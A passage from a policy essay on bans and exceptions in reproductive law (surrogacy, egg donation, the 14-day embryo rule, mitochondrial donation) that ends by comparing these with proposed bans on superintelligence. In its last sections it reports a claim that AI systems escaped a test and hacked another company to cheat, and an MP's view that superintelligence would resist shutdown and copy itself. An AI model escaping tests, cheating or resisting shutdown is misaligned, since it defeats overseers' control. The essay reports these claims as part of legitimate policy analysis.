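Courts have meanwhile continued to protect children whose parents may have used surrogates. In a case reported on 4 December 2026, a woman had asked to postpone a criminal sentence because she had a child under three. Judges refused, suspecting that a surrogate in Ukraine had carried the child. The woman had shown no medical records of a pregnancy, and the police had no record of her crossing the border. NT+ Diritto's *Non può essere negato il differimento di pena alla madre sospettata* explains that the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary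 court, annulled the refusal. It held that unproven surrogacy could not cancel rights that came from raising the child. The case shows how hard surrogacy is to prove even when judges strongly suspect it, although the woman was not being prosecuted for surrogacy.

This difficulty makes enforcement uneven. Most Italians who use surrogates are reportedly heterosexual couples, who can come home with a foreign birth certificate and say that the woman gave birth. Two men can't say this, so the law will be easiest to enforce against male couples. In BioNews' *Italy faces backlash over surrogacy and LGBTQ families*, the anthropologist Corinna Guerzoni said that the law attacks the openness of same-sex families about how they had their children.

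### The child already exists

A government that bans surrogacy wants to prevent surrogate births, but when parents arrive at the border with a baby, the birth has already happened, and the state has to decide whether to recognise them as the parents. If it refuses, the child, who has done nothing wrong, may have no legal family and sometimes no nationality. If it recognises them, other couples learn that they can safely do the same.

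In Europe the limits come from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. No treaty gives anyone a right to use a surrogate, as *Towards an international consensus on cross-border surrogacy* (Valc, 2025) explains. But once a child is living with the intended parents, Article 8 can protect their relationship, depending on how they live rather than on their legal status. A child's right to private life also includes a right to an identity.

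In *Mennesson v. France*, in June 2014, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the case of twins whom a surrogate in California had carried for a French couple. The husband was their genetic father. France let the family live together but refused to record the couple as the parents. The Court found no violation of the right to family life, since the family lived much like any other. But it found that France had violated the twins' right to private life, because they could not be sure of French nationality, could inherit from the couple only as strangers would, and could not have even their genetic father legally recognised as their parent.

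The Court ruled the other way in *Paradiso and Campanelli v. Italy* in January 2017. An Italian couple had brought home a baby from Moscow, believing that the clinic had used the husband's sperm. According to GLOBALCIT's *Italy's new surrogacy law could leave children at the risk of statelessness*, they could not prove any genetic link, and the authorities took the child into care at nine months old. The Grand Chamber held that the couple had not had the child long enough to form a family in the legal sense, and that Italy was entitled to enforce its adoption rules.

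The genetic link was the most important of several differences between the cases. The Mennesson twins were parties to their case, so the judges had to consider their rights directly. In the Italian case only the adults could complain, and the child had already gone to another family. The Mennessons had also raised their daughters for over a decade. The outcomes of later cases have mostly depended on whether there was a genetic link.

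| Case | Genetic link to an intended parent | What the state did | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mennesson v. France (2014) | Yes, the father | Left the family together but refused to record the parents | Yes, of the children's rights |
| Paradiso and Campanelli v. Italy (2017) | None proved | Removed the child | No |
| An Icelandic couple (2021) | None | Refused to register the couple as parents but let them care for the child | No |
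| A child born in Ukraine, against Italy (2023) | Yes, the father | Refused to recognise either parent, leaving the child without a nationality | Yes, of the child's rights |

In the last of these cases, Italy had to pay the child €15,000 in damages, according to Il Globo's *Italy violated rights of child born through surrogacy*. The ruling also means that Italy cannot use the child's legal status to punish the parents. Sill (2026), in *Italy's extraterritorial surrogacy prohibition*, warns that the 2024 law could still leave children stateless. Parents who fear prosecution have a reason to leave a birth unregistered or mislead officials about it.

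Italian courts usually compromise by refusing to register the second parent automatically but allowing that parent to adopt. In one such case, from Pesaro, a man adopted his partner's child, who had been born through surrogacy in the United States. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the judges held that the child needed protection regardless of how the birth came about. The ban on surrogacy remains official policy. In a case the Corte di Cassazione (2026) published in March, a lower court had refused to register a birth because surrogacy was contrary to public policy, although prosecutors had already dropped their charge.

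Even some people who share the law's view of dignity doubt that the law can work. In *Il totem del “reato universale” e quei bambini dimenticati dal Parlamento*, the retired judge Luccioli (2023) argues that surrogacy always offends the dignity of mother and child because it reduces the woman to a container and makes the child an object of exchange. But Luccioli thinks the "universal crime" has no practical use and accuses parliament of forgetting the children who already exist.

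Cloning would create the same problem. If a couple came home with a cloned baby, no European court would let the state treat the child as an illegal import, so the authorities could punish only the adults. China likewise imprisoned He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies but did not punish the children.

### How the surrogacy trade moved

Customers have also had to follow the clinics from country to country. India attracted many foreign couples with low prices until its government closed surrogacy to foreigners in 2015. Thailand did the same that year, after scandals involving foreign parents. According to Blitz Quotidiano, Italians went to India, the United States, Canada, Crete and Israel before Ukraine became their favourite destination.

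The Radiocor report of November 2026 gives an estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 surrogate births a year in Ukraine, about 90 percent of them for foreigners. A Ukrainian surrogate receives about $350 a month during pregnancy and $15,000 to $20,000 after the birth, the latter being three or four times the average annual income. Il Sussidiario's *Utero in affitto “approvato” in Italia* says that the trade moved entirely from Ukraine to Georgia after Russia's invasion in 2022, which seems exaggerated given the number of births still estimated in Ukraine. Georgia's government announced in 2023 that it would exclude foreigners too, but the Radiocor report still lists Georgia as a destination.

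Clinics and agencies can also divide the process between countries. *Commercial Surrogacy*, a review of the subject, gives the example of two men who get donor eggs from South Africa, find a surrogate and have the embryo transferred in Georgia, and fly her to the United States for the birth. The authorities in each country see only part of the arrangement, so it is hard for them to say where the surrogacy took place.

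India's and Thailand's closures stopped much of the surrogacy trade from using Indian and Thai women, though they did not end the trade. A country can protect surrogates who live there by closing its clinics. It can do much less for surrogates its residents hire abroad, because the clinic, the contract and the surrogate are beyond the reach of its ban.

Host countries are also better placed to prosecute. In October 2024 police at Buenos Aires airport arrested two Italians about to fly home with a baby girl born to an Argentine woman about two weeks earlier, according to ANSA's *Italians held in Argentina over baby born via surrogacy* (2024). Grotti's *Inizia in Grecia il maxiprocesso all'utero in affitto* (2026) reports that two years later the managers of Greece's best-known surrogacy clinic went on trial for human trafficking "on an industrial scale". Greece permits only unpaid surrogacy.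 Its prosecutors can seize the clinic's records and question the surrogates, which an Italian prosecutor would struggle to do.

This helps explain why opponents of surrogacy want a worldwide ban. As long as one affordable country accepts foreign clients, bans elsewhere can only make people travel farther.

### Egg-donation bans in retreat

Most European countries that once banned egg donation now allow it. Norway's parliament voted to allow it in 2020. CNE.news' *Swiss National Council proposes legalisation egg cell donation* names Switzerland and Germany as the last two countries in Europe with a ban. It overlooks Turkey, which also has one, but is right that few European countries still ban egg donation.

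The Swiss *Reproductive Medicine Act* of 1998 lists the protection of human dignity among its purposes. It prohibits egg donation but allows married couples to use donated sperm. A parliamentary committee called this unequal treatment, and in 2021 parliament told the government to draft a reform. One of the government's reasons for its plan was that many residents were going abroad, mostly for donor eggs. The government views this trend with concern, according to BioNews' *Easing restrictions*, and IamExpat reports that it worries about the welfare of donors and children when treatment takes place elsewhere. Clinics abroad may, for example, keep the donor anonymous, so the child can never find out who she was.

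The Swiss government has promised to publish a draft for consultation by the end of 2026, according to Swissinfo. The draft would also open sperm and egg donation to unmarried couples. Surrogacy would remain illegal even though Swiss couples also travel for it, so travel cannot be the whole reason for the reform. Egg donation is easier to legalise because sperm donation is already legal and the woman who wants the child carries it herself.

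Germany could relax its rules on egg donation while tightening those on surrogacy. Brosius-Gersdorf argues for legalizing egg donation on the same ground, its unequal treatment compared with sperm donation. The German surrogacy bill would punish people who go abroad for surrogacy, as Italy does.

### Travel as a safety valve

The Belgian bioethicist Guido Pennings has argued that travel abroad works as a safety valve, which can help a ban survive. The people who most want a forbidden treatment are also the most likely to campaign for it, and they have less reason to spend years fighting the law at home if they can get the treatment in a neighboring country. The majority keeps a law that expresses its values, the minority can still have children, and countries with different moral views can coexist.

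Germany fits this account well. Its ban on egg donation has lasted since 1990, while Germans have gone to the Czech Republic for treatment. Italy's donor ban also survived its referendum while couples could go to Spain. We cannot know how strong the opposition would have been in either country if the borders had been closed.

The main objection to treating travel as a safety valve is that only people with money can use it. *Crossborder reproductive care* (Pennings 2009), a study of foreign patients in Belgium, lists unequal access and evasion of the law among the ethical problems that travel raises. The patients left behind are also badly placed to campaign, because they are poorer and infertility is a private matter. A law may therefore look widely accepted because its most influential opponents have gone abroad for treatment.

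According to *Attitudes toward Regulations of Reproductive Care in the European Union*, a European task force that included Pennings recommended that countries loosen their rules so that fewer patients would have to travel. One can support this recommendation and still defend travel, which may be better than an inescapable ban but worse than treatment at home.

Over time, travel also creates pressure for repeal. Couples come back with children whom their neighbours, doctors and judges get to know, and the feared harm may not appear. The inequality between couples who can afford to travel and those who can't also becomes more visible. That inequality persuaded the Italian court after ten years, and travel later became one of the Swiss government's reasons for reform. So travel probably delays repeal more than it prevents it, at least for treatments that most people come to regard as ordinary.

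Italy has now tried to stop couples from going abroad for surrogacy. If Pennings is right, couples who used to leave quietly should start to fight the ban itself, and the 50 planning legal challenges may be the first of them. But only a few hundred Italian couples a year were going, and many voters share the government's disgust at surrogacy. If prosecutors still find it too hard to prove anything, most of those couples may keep travelling and say less about it when they return.

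## Handling demands for exceptions: the limits on embryo research

People who want something their country forbids can go abroad for it or ask their legislature for an exception. Scientists who study human embryos have been asking for exceptions since the first test-tube baby. Many people think destroying a human embryo is wrong at any age, yet most countries that permit the research have set the same 14-day limit.

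### The fourteen-day rule

The 14-day rule bars scientists from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes sooner. The primitive streak is a line of cells that forms at about day 15, when the embryo starts to develop distinct tissues, including the forerunner of the brain and spinal cord.

An American government ethics board first proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, the year after Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation. It chose 14 days because implantation is complete by then, meaning the embryo has attached to the womb. In 1982 the British government set up its own committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, whose 1984 report based the limit on the formation of the primitive streak. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* explains that until the streak forms, an embryo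 can still split into twins or merge with another embryo. The argument is that a person has to be one particular individual, so an embryo that could still become two people is not yet a person. A critic can reply that an embryo able to divide may still be a single living thing until it does.

The committee did not claim to have settled that dispute. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, it considered evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and 695 submissions from the public, but never published the evidence or explained how it had affected the recommendations. It also declined to say when human life begins. *The beginning of becoming a human* recounts that the committee considered answers to such questions "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements", and asked instead how late scientists could justifiably destroy an embryo. Warnock later admitted that the number was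 arbitrary. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14", and she thought a clear limit was more important.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime in Britain to exceed the 14-day limit on embryo research. An American expert panel endorsed the same limit in 1994. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* lists the United States, Japan, China and the Netherlands among the countries that follow the rule, though in some places it is a professional guideline rather than a law.

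The 14-day rule was a compromise. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* describes a range of opinion, from people who give an embryo the same moral status as anyone else to people who consider it a collection of cells. The rule required the first group to tolerate the destruction of embryos and the second to accept a time limit. But the limit did not restrict scientists' work at the time. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* notes that keeping an embryo alive outside the body was still a challenge in 1979, and two weeks seemed more than enough. For over thirty years nobody could grow an embryo long enough to break the rule, so it was symbolic by the test used for the cloning bans.

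### What happened when scientists reached the limit

In 2016 one team in the United States and another in Britain reported growing human embryos for 12 to 13 days, longer than anyone before them. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that both ended their experiments by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. Continuing would have been a crime for the British scientists, while the Americans stopped out of respect for an international norm.

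These teams were capable and had money and a scientific reason to continue, but they stopped because of a rule. The history of cloning has no equivalent case. Nobody knows how much longer their embryos would have lived, so the rule may have prevented only a few more days of growth. But according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because the embryos would die anyway. The rule has therefore probably limited this research since 2016.

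Scientists soon wanted to change the 14-day limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work and called for public discussion of the limit, but this didn't change any country's law. In 2024 Britain's licensing body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

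Researchers call days 14 to 28 a black box. Important stages of development happen then, and errors in those stages may lead to some miscarriages and congenital disorders. After day 28, scientists can study tissue from miscarriages and abortions. Apart from the moral objection, opponents of a longer limit point out that scientists are still learning how to study days 7 to 14, and that an embryo kept in a dish for longer may not develop as it would in a womb.

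The case for 28 days depends on what scientists need to know, whereas the case for 14 days depended on a change in the embryo. Anyone who accepted the old limit because an embryo becomes an individual at that point has no reason to accept the new one. Supporters can at least say that 28 days is not arbitrary either, since scientists have less need for laboratory embryos after that point, when other tissue is available.

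The British government has not acted on the recommendation. In July 2025 a minister said the health department had "no current plans" to extend the limit (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025). On 4 June 2026 Ruth Deech, a former head of the HFEA, asked the House of Lords for urgent reform of the 1990 Act, including a power to extend the limit by statutory instrument, which needs no new Act. The government answered that it had no time for reform in the current session (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The HFEA also seems to have other priorities. In its briefing for that debate, *House of Lords debate* (2026), it asked for changes on patient safety, online clinics and fines, and did not mention the 14-day limit.

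Public opinion may favour extending the 14-day limit, but the evidence is limited. BioNews' *Public open to doubling of 14-day limit on embryo research* describes a public dialogue in which many participants supported an extension. A group of developmental biologists, who had an interest in the answer, helped pay for it. The Nuffield Council has since run a larger exercise, including a Citizens' Summit of more than 100 people in 2026, and postponed its final report from the middle of the year to the autumn. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue*, a page updated on 3 December, still presents the future of the rule as an open question.

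France's parliamentary office for science and technology went a little further in its June 2026 review of the country's bioethics law. *L'évaluation de l'application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021* (Leseul, Berthet and colleagues, 2026) recommended letting scientists grow embryos beyond 14 days by special permission, in gradual steps up to day 21. It also recommended a new legal limit of 21 days for embryo models. Parliament is not due to revise the law until 2028.

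### Mitochondrial donation

Britain has made one exception that affects babies as well as laboratory embryos. It concerns mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Children inherit the 37 mitochondrial genes only from their mother. Faults in these genes cause incurable and sometimes fatal disease in about one in 5,000 births.

If only some of a woman's mitochondrial DNA is faulty, doctors can test her embryos and choose one with little of the faulty DNA. But if all or nearly all of it is faulty, none of her embryos is likely to be suitable. Mitochondrial donation gives such a woman a chance to have a healthier child who is still genetically hers. The Newcastle team that developed the British treatment uses a method called pronuclear transfer.

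1. Embryologists fertilise the patient's egg and a donor's egg, normally with sperm from the patient's partner.
2. Eight to thirteen hours later, each egg contains two pronuclei, which hold the chromosomes from the egg and the sperm. The embryologists remove the pronuclei from both eggs.
3. They put the couple's pronuclei into the donor's emptied egg and discard the donor's pronuclei.
4. The rebuilt egg grows for five or six days, and a doctor then transfers it to the patient's womb or freezes it for later.

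The child gets nuclear DNA from the couple and almost all of its mitochondria from the donor, which is why newspapers wrote about "three-parent babies". A second method, maternal spindle transfer, moves the mother's chromosomes before fertilisation. *Relatively (im) material* points out that this method discards an egg, whereas pronuclear transfer discards a day-old fertilised egg. The difference matters to people who object to destroying embryos.

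Pronuclear transfer uses much the same laboratory skills as cloning, but it does not copy anyone, because the chromosomes come from a new combination of egg and sperm. It did conflict with the ban on altering inherited DNA, because the 2008 Act allowed clinics to implant only embryos whose nuclear and mitochondrial DNA had not been altered. A girl born through mitochondrial donation can also pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children, and her daughters can pass them on to theirs. Supporters replied that the treatment does not change the nuclear genes, which shape nearly all inherited traits.

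The Newcastle team obtained a research licence in 2005 and reported some success in 2008, while Parliament was revising the law. The new Act let ministers make regulations permitting treatment for serious mitochondrial disease. The HFEA advised the government on the ethics and science in March 2013, and in 2015 both Houses of Parliament voted by large majorities for regulations allowing the two methods. It was a free vote, in which the parties let their members follow their consciences.

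The safeguards are strict. The HFEA licenses the clinic and the person who performs the transfer, and a committee must approve each patient. The clinic offers donation only to women for whom embryo testing is unlikely to work. One British rule makes the treatment harder to check by barring clinics from testing how much faulty DNA came into the rebuilt embryos with the pronuclei.

The first full results came out in July 2025, ten years after the vote. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) reported that 32 women had received approval. The table compares those who had reached the fertilisation stage with women who had their embryos tested instead.

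| Outcome | Mitochondrial donation | Embryo testing |
|---|---|---|
| Women who reached the fertilisation stage | 22 | 39 |
| Women with a confirmed pregnancy | 8 | 16 |
| Babies born | 8, including identical twins; one pregnancy continuing | 18 |
| Share of mitochondrial DNA in the baby's blood that was faulty | Undetectable to 16 percent | Undetectable to 7 percent, among the 10 babies with results |

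A routine test detected no faulty DNA in five of the eight babies born through donation. The other three had levels of 5, 12 and 16 percent, which doctors consider too low to cause symptoms. The team could not explain the two highest figures. No baby was reported to have an abnormality at birth, but doctors found a heart anomaly in one child from each group. Both children had 5 percent faulty DNA or less, so the inherited disease is not an obvious cause.

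These results are encouraging, but eight young children are too few to show that the treatment is safe. The faulty DNA can also increase as an embryo develops. Hyslop and colleagues cite a study of spindle transfer in which 40 to 60 percent of one baby's mitochondrial DNA, out of six babies studied, came from the mother. They call mitochondrial donation a "risk reduction strategy" because it may not always prevent the disease.

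Australia legalised mitochondrial donation in 2022, seven years after Britain. The law, known as Maeve's Law after a girl with mitochondrial disease, allows research and a clinical trial before any wider use. According to *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA*, a review from May 2026, no other country has legally regulated pronuclear transfer.

### How supporters win an exception

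Supporters of embryo research and of mitochondrial donation won over the British Parliament in much the same way.

| Step | Embryo research (1990) | Mitochondrial donation (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would benefit | Infertile couples | Women likely to pass on a serious mitochondrial disease |
| Narrow technical definition | 14 days or the primitive streak | Two named methods, for one type of disease |
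| Licensing body | HFEA approves each research project | HFEA approves each patient |
| Public consultation | Warnock committee | HFEA consultation before its 2013 advice |
| Decision | Free vote | Free vote |

The patients probably mattered most. Of the 21 women in the Newcastle programme who had a baby after donation or embryo testing, six had already given birth to an affected child. Such women are as hard to refuse as the patients who asked American senators to permit research cloning. Supporters of reproductive cloning have never had a comparable group of patients.

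The narrow definition helped legislators who were sympathetic but worried about what might come next. They could vote to allow two methods for one type of disease without accepting a general right for parents to change a child's DNA. Licensing also spared them from deciding which women were ill enough to qualify. A licensing body can therefore make an exception easier to grant, even when its purpose is to keep the exception small.

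Consultation and a free vote were less persuasive, but they made the result easier to accept. Opponents had a chance to object, and no party had to impose its policy on members who believed embryos are people. Drafters of a ban should expect the first serious request for an exception to come from a small group of sympathetic people with no good alternative. It may be wise to decide in advance who will hear that request and what the applicants would have to prove.

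### Whether one exception leads to another

The slippery-slope argument is that a legislature should refuse even a reasonable exception because it will lead to unreasonable ones. One version is that if the reason for the first exception applies equally well to the next case, it would be inconsistent to refuse. The other is that once a practice is legal, the public gets used to it, and the people who depend on it ask for more exceptions.

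French embryo research is good evidence that exceptions can weaken a ban. In 2004 Parliament made an exception to its ban for research on embryonic stem cells. Burgermeister's *France green lights stem cells* reported that the exception would last five years and cover only work towards treatments for serious disease. Parliament kept the ban in principle in 2011, again with exceptions, but abandoned the principle in 2013, according to Alliance VITA, a French campaign group that sees these changes as a steady loss of protection for the embryo. The group counts about 80 research teams that now have permission. Research no longer needs a medical purpose and may instead aim "to improve knowledge of human biology", according to the Agence de la biomédecine's *Legal framework*.

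Within nine years, a temporary exception for serious disease became a general permission, subject to approval. Germany's one change to its stem cell cut-off date was much smaller, but it also widened an exception.

The ban on reproductive cloning did not weaken when the limits on research did. Brahic reported in *France allows stem cell work* that the French law that first permitted stem cell research also made reproductive cloning a "crime against the human species". Britain still forbids it too. In almost two decades, ministers have used their power under the 2008 Act only to allow mitochondrial donation, though critics had feared that the power would lead to cloning.

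This is weaker evidence against the slippery slope than it looks, because few people wanted to clone a child. France's ban on creating embryos for research is a better test, since some scientists would like to create them. French researchers may use only embryos left over from fertility treatment and donated by the couples. Parliament has kept the ban through every revision of the law, and Leseul and colleagues recommend keeping it, though they propose a longer time limit. They point out that France accepted the Oviedo Convention's ban on creating embryos for research when it ratified the treaty in 2012. The treaty may have helped keep this rule in place while Parliament relaxed the others.

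The logical version of the argument explains this pattern fairly well. The usual case for using leftover embryos is that they would otherwise go to waste, which is no reason to create new ones, let alone to clone a child. But most of the case for growing an embryo to day 14 also supports growing it to day 15, so supporters of the research have trouble explaining why they should stop at day 14.

Mitochondrial donation could lead to heritable genome editing in the same way. A couple certain to pass on a disease through their nuclear genes could ask for an exception for the same reasons as the Newcastle patients. Britain has not granted one, and the safety of editing is still in doubt. If editing became reliable, legislators who supported mitochondrial donation would have to explain why nuclear genes should be treated differently. Outside Britain, spindle transfer has already been used for more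 than preventing mitochondrial disease. The six babies in the study that Hyslop and colleagues cite were born to couples who wanted treatment for infertility.

### Whether a rule that changes is a failure

Some people think revising a rule helps it keep working. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics argues that Parliament should update the 1990 Act before technology overtakes it, because otherwise governments and courts may have to react in a hurry, as they did over cloning in 2001. The HFEA wants a longer limit, but also wants the law to keep recognising the embryo's "special status". On this view, the principle is that embryos deserve some protection, and the 14-day limit was only one way of applying it.

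Other people see the proposed revision as proof that no limit is permanent. Scientists accepted the 14-day limit when they could not keep embryos alive in the lab that long, and some began asking for 28 days within a few years of getting close. If legislators agreed to the extension, opponents of embryo research would learn that such a compromise lasts only until it restricts research, and they would have little reason to accept another.

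Which view is right depends on what the limit was for. If it marks the point when an embryo gains a moral claim on us, better laboratory methods are no reason to move it, because the embryo has not changed. If it was a settlement between people who disagree, they can negotiate a new one, but the side that makes concessions should get something in return. The French proposal comes closer to such an exchange than the British one, since it would add a limit on embryo models and keep the ban on creating embryos for research.

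The British limit has survived a decade in which scientists could have used more time, partly because changing it requires a new Act and governments would rather spend their time on other things. The regulator now wants to change the limit, and Deech's proposal would remove that obstacle. The power to permit mitochondrial donation has stayed narrow because the Act names the type of disease it covers. A power to extend a time limit would need a similar restriction, such as a maximum number of days, or ministers could keep extending the limit with one vote in each House.

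## Applying the precedents to a ban on superintelligence

In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government in the House of Lords what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence, as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) records. One peer recommended treating superintelligence the way Britain treated embryo research, by following the approach of Mary Warnock's committee. Another, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), replied that a Lords committee had recommended the same thing eight years earlier and that nobody had acted on it.

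Warnock's approach permits research under licence, up to a fixed limit. Most current proposals would instead prohibit superintelligence outright, permanently or until someone shows it is safe.

### What campaigners and legislators propose

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Main ground | What would end the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Developing AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | Safety, human control and public consent | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in |
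| Draft treaty (November 2025) | Creating AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | Risk of human extinction | Adequate safeguards, perhaps decades away |
| American bill (September 2026) | Developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity | Human control | No stated condition |
| British bill (September 2026) | Developing or operating AI that could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the state | National security | No stated condition |

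The Future of Life Institute's statement has the most varied supporters. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, two evangelical leaders and Prince Harry (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Not all of them want a permanent ban. Bengio describes what scientists must work out to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, says the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The proposal is still a moratorium in the sense used for cloning, because the prohibition would end when its conditions were met.

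The institute's American poll found that 64 percent of respondents wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. It also found that 73 percent wanted "robust regulation", which covers much milder measures. Tegmark announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5 percent supported the present lack of regulation. That counts everyone who didn't choose the status quo as an opponent of the race. Even the 64 percent supported only a conditional ban, and the poll was released by campaigners. Public opposition to human cloning was higher and didn't depend on such a condition.

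Dignity plays a small part in the case for a ban on superintelligence. The institute's press release lists "erosion of dignity and human control" among several concerns, along with unemployment, lost liberties and extinction. The former Irish president Mary Robinson wants AI that "serves dignity and justice", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls the creation of superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, appeals to consent, complaining that no developer has asked humanity whether this is acceptable. In March 2026 the institute also announced a set of "pro-human" AI principles from conservative, progressive and civil society groups. The term "pro-human" is closer to the idea of the dignity of the species than anything in the bills, but the principles state a movement's goals and are not a draft law.

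*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) bases its case on risk alone. It starts from the claim in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI nearer 10 percent, and the paper also covers how governments should respond if the risk is only that high. The word "premature" in the title implies that a later attempt might be acceptable.

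The American bill, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, combines a ban with a moratorium. It would prohibit superintelligence without any condition for lifting the ban, and would separately pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill has little chance of passing. Forkast reported that it had no cosponsors before the November elections, and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* pointed out that it conflicts with the Trump administration's support for AI development.

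In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the extinction risk from AI, wrote the bill. The Commons was supposed to debate it at second reading on 13 November, but did not. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 private members' bills for that day without it, and UK Parliament's list for 4 December omits it too. On 19 November the Welsh MP Ben Lake led a debate on advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes it as the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating such systems. It was a general debate, so it did not move the bill forward.

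### The argument from cloning, premise by premise

Tegmark's case for thinking that such a ban could work has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Human cloning was feasible and would have been profitable.
2. Society stopped it.
3. Moral rejection, expressed in law, was what stopped it.
4. Superintelligence resembles cloning in the ways that matter.
5. So moral rejection, expressed in law, can stop superintelligence.

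The first premise was false when most countries passed their laws. Cloning has probably become feasible since then, but the profits are still hypothetical. The second premise is true only in a weak sense, because "stopped" implies that a capable team was on its way to making a clone, and no such team is known.

The third premise overstates the law's effect, since weak demand and other obstacles can explain most of the record. Repugnance may have kept governments from funding cloning research, but withholding public money only hinders research that depends on it, and private companies are funding the race to superintelligence.

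Advocates can still cite cloning against the claim that every possible technology gets built. To show that bans can change behaviour, they have better examples in the American rifle laser, Israelis' kidney purchases abroad and the 14-day limit on embryo research. In each case, people were able to go ahead and had a reason to, but stopped because of a rule or the prospect of one. However, none of them believed that a rival who carried on would gain power over them, which is what many governments and companies fear about AI.

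### How superintelligence compares with cloning

The fourth premise needs a closer look, since the two technologies differ in both directions.

| Feature | Reproductive cloning | Superintelligence | Easier to ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Weak and mostly hypothetical | Strong; several rich companies are trying to build it | Cloning |
| Military value | Almost none | Possibly decisive, unless nobody could control it | Cloning |
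| Forbidden act | One medical step, the transfer to a womb | A level of ability that a system may reach gradually | Cloning |
| Visibility of a breach | The work is hard to hide, the child easy | Large data centres are hard to hide, a model's abilities easy | Unclear |
| Substitutes | Donors, embryo testing, reprogrammed cells | Less capable or more specialised AI | Cloning |
| Points of control | Clinics, egg donors and surrogates, in many countries | Advanced chips and large data centres | Superintelligence |

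Demand is the largest difference between reproductive cloning and superintelligence. No one ever sold a cloned child, and no established industry had as much to lose from a cloning ban as AI companies would from a ban on superintelligence. These companies already earn large revenues from general-purpose models. A ban that spared existing models would not affect today's customers, but the companies and their investors expect more from the next models and would fight any cap on ability.

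Governments could change their minds about the military value of superintelligence. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel argues that superintelligence would not be a weapon that any country could wield, but "a threat actor in its own right". If defence ministries came to believe this, they would have a selfish reason to support a ban, much as the Pentagon gave up blinding lasers once it decided it did not need them. If they think a rival might control the technology, the better comparison is autonomous weapons, on which the leading powers have refused to accept binding limits. The disagreement over whether any country could control superintelligence probably matters more than any other to the prospects of a treaty, and cloning offers no evidence about it.

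A substitute helps a ban most when it draws researchers away from the forbidden act, as reprogrammed cells did. The actor Stephen Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who both signed the institute's statement, argue that people can get what they need from AI without superintelligence. They may be right, but a better general-purpose model for medicine or programming is also a step towards superintelligence, so building one doesn't draw developers away from it. Specialised systems, such as a program that only predicts how proteins fold, would be a closer equivalent to Yamanaka's reprogrammed cells.

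Some differences favour a ban. Cloning threatened the child and perhaps a shared idea of parenthood, but the average voter had no personal reason to fear it. Superintelligence could endanger everyone, including the people who build it and the officials who would enforce the law. Recent accidents have made the danger easier to imagine. Sobel cites OpenAI's admission that its systems escaped from a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find information that would help them cheat. Incidents like this could convince indifferent governments that the threat is real, as the Chinese laser advertisement did in 1995.

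A court can also order the destruction of a computer model, which no court would do to a cloned or edited child. This avoids the problem that weakened the surrogacy bans, where the authorities had to recognise families formed in breach of the law, but only if the authorities find the model in time and no copies survive. The bans on heritable editing and surrogacy could tolerate some breaches, since each one affected a few people and the state could punish the adults later. If Sobel is right that a superintelligent system would resist shutdown and copy itself, punishment afterwards would be useless, and a single breach, like that of the ban on edited babies in 2018, might mean the ban had failed completely.

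### Banning something that does not exist

Laws can ban things that do not yet exist, although some critics claim otherwise. The Oviedo Convention banned heritable changes to the genome two decades before He Jiankui made any, and most cloning laws are older than the first cloned human embryo.

The objection is more serious as a claim about definitions. In the Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko said that, paradoxically, the best definition of superintelligence came from a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), the paper ranks systems on five levels, starting with one that matches an unskilled human. Such a scale describes progress well, but a criminal court needs a test it can apply to a particular system at a particular time.

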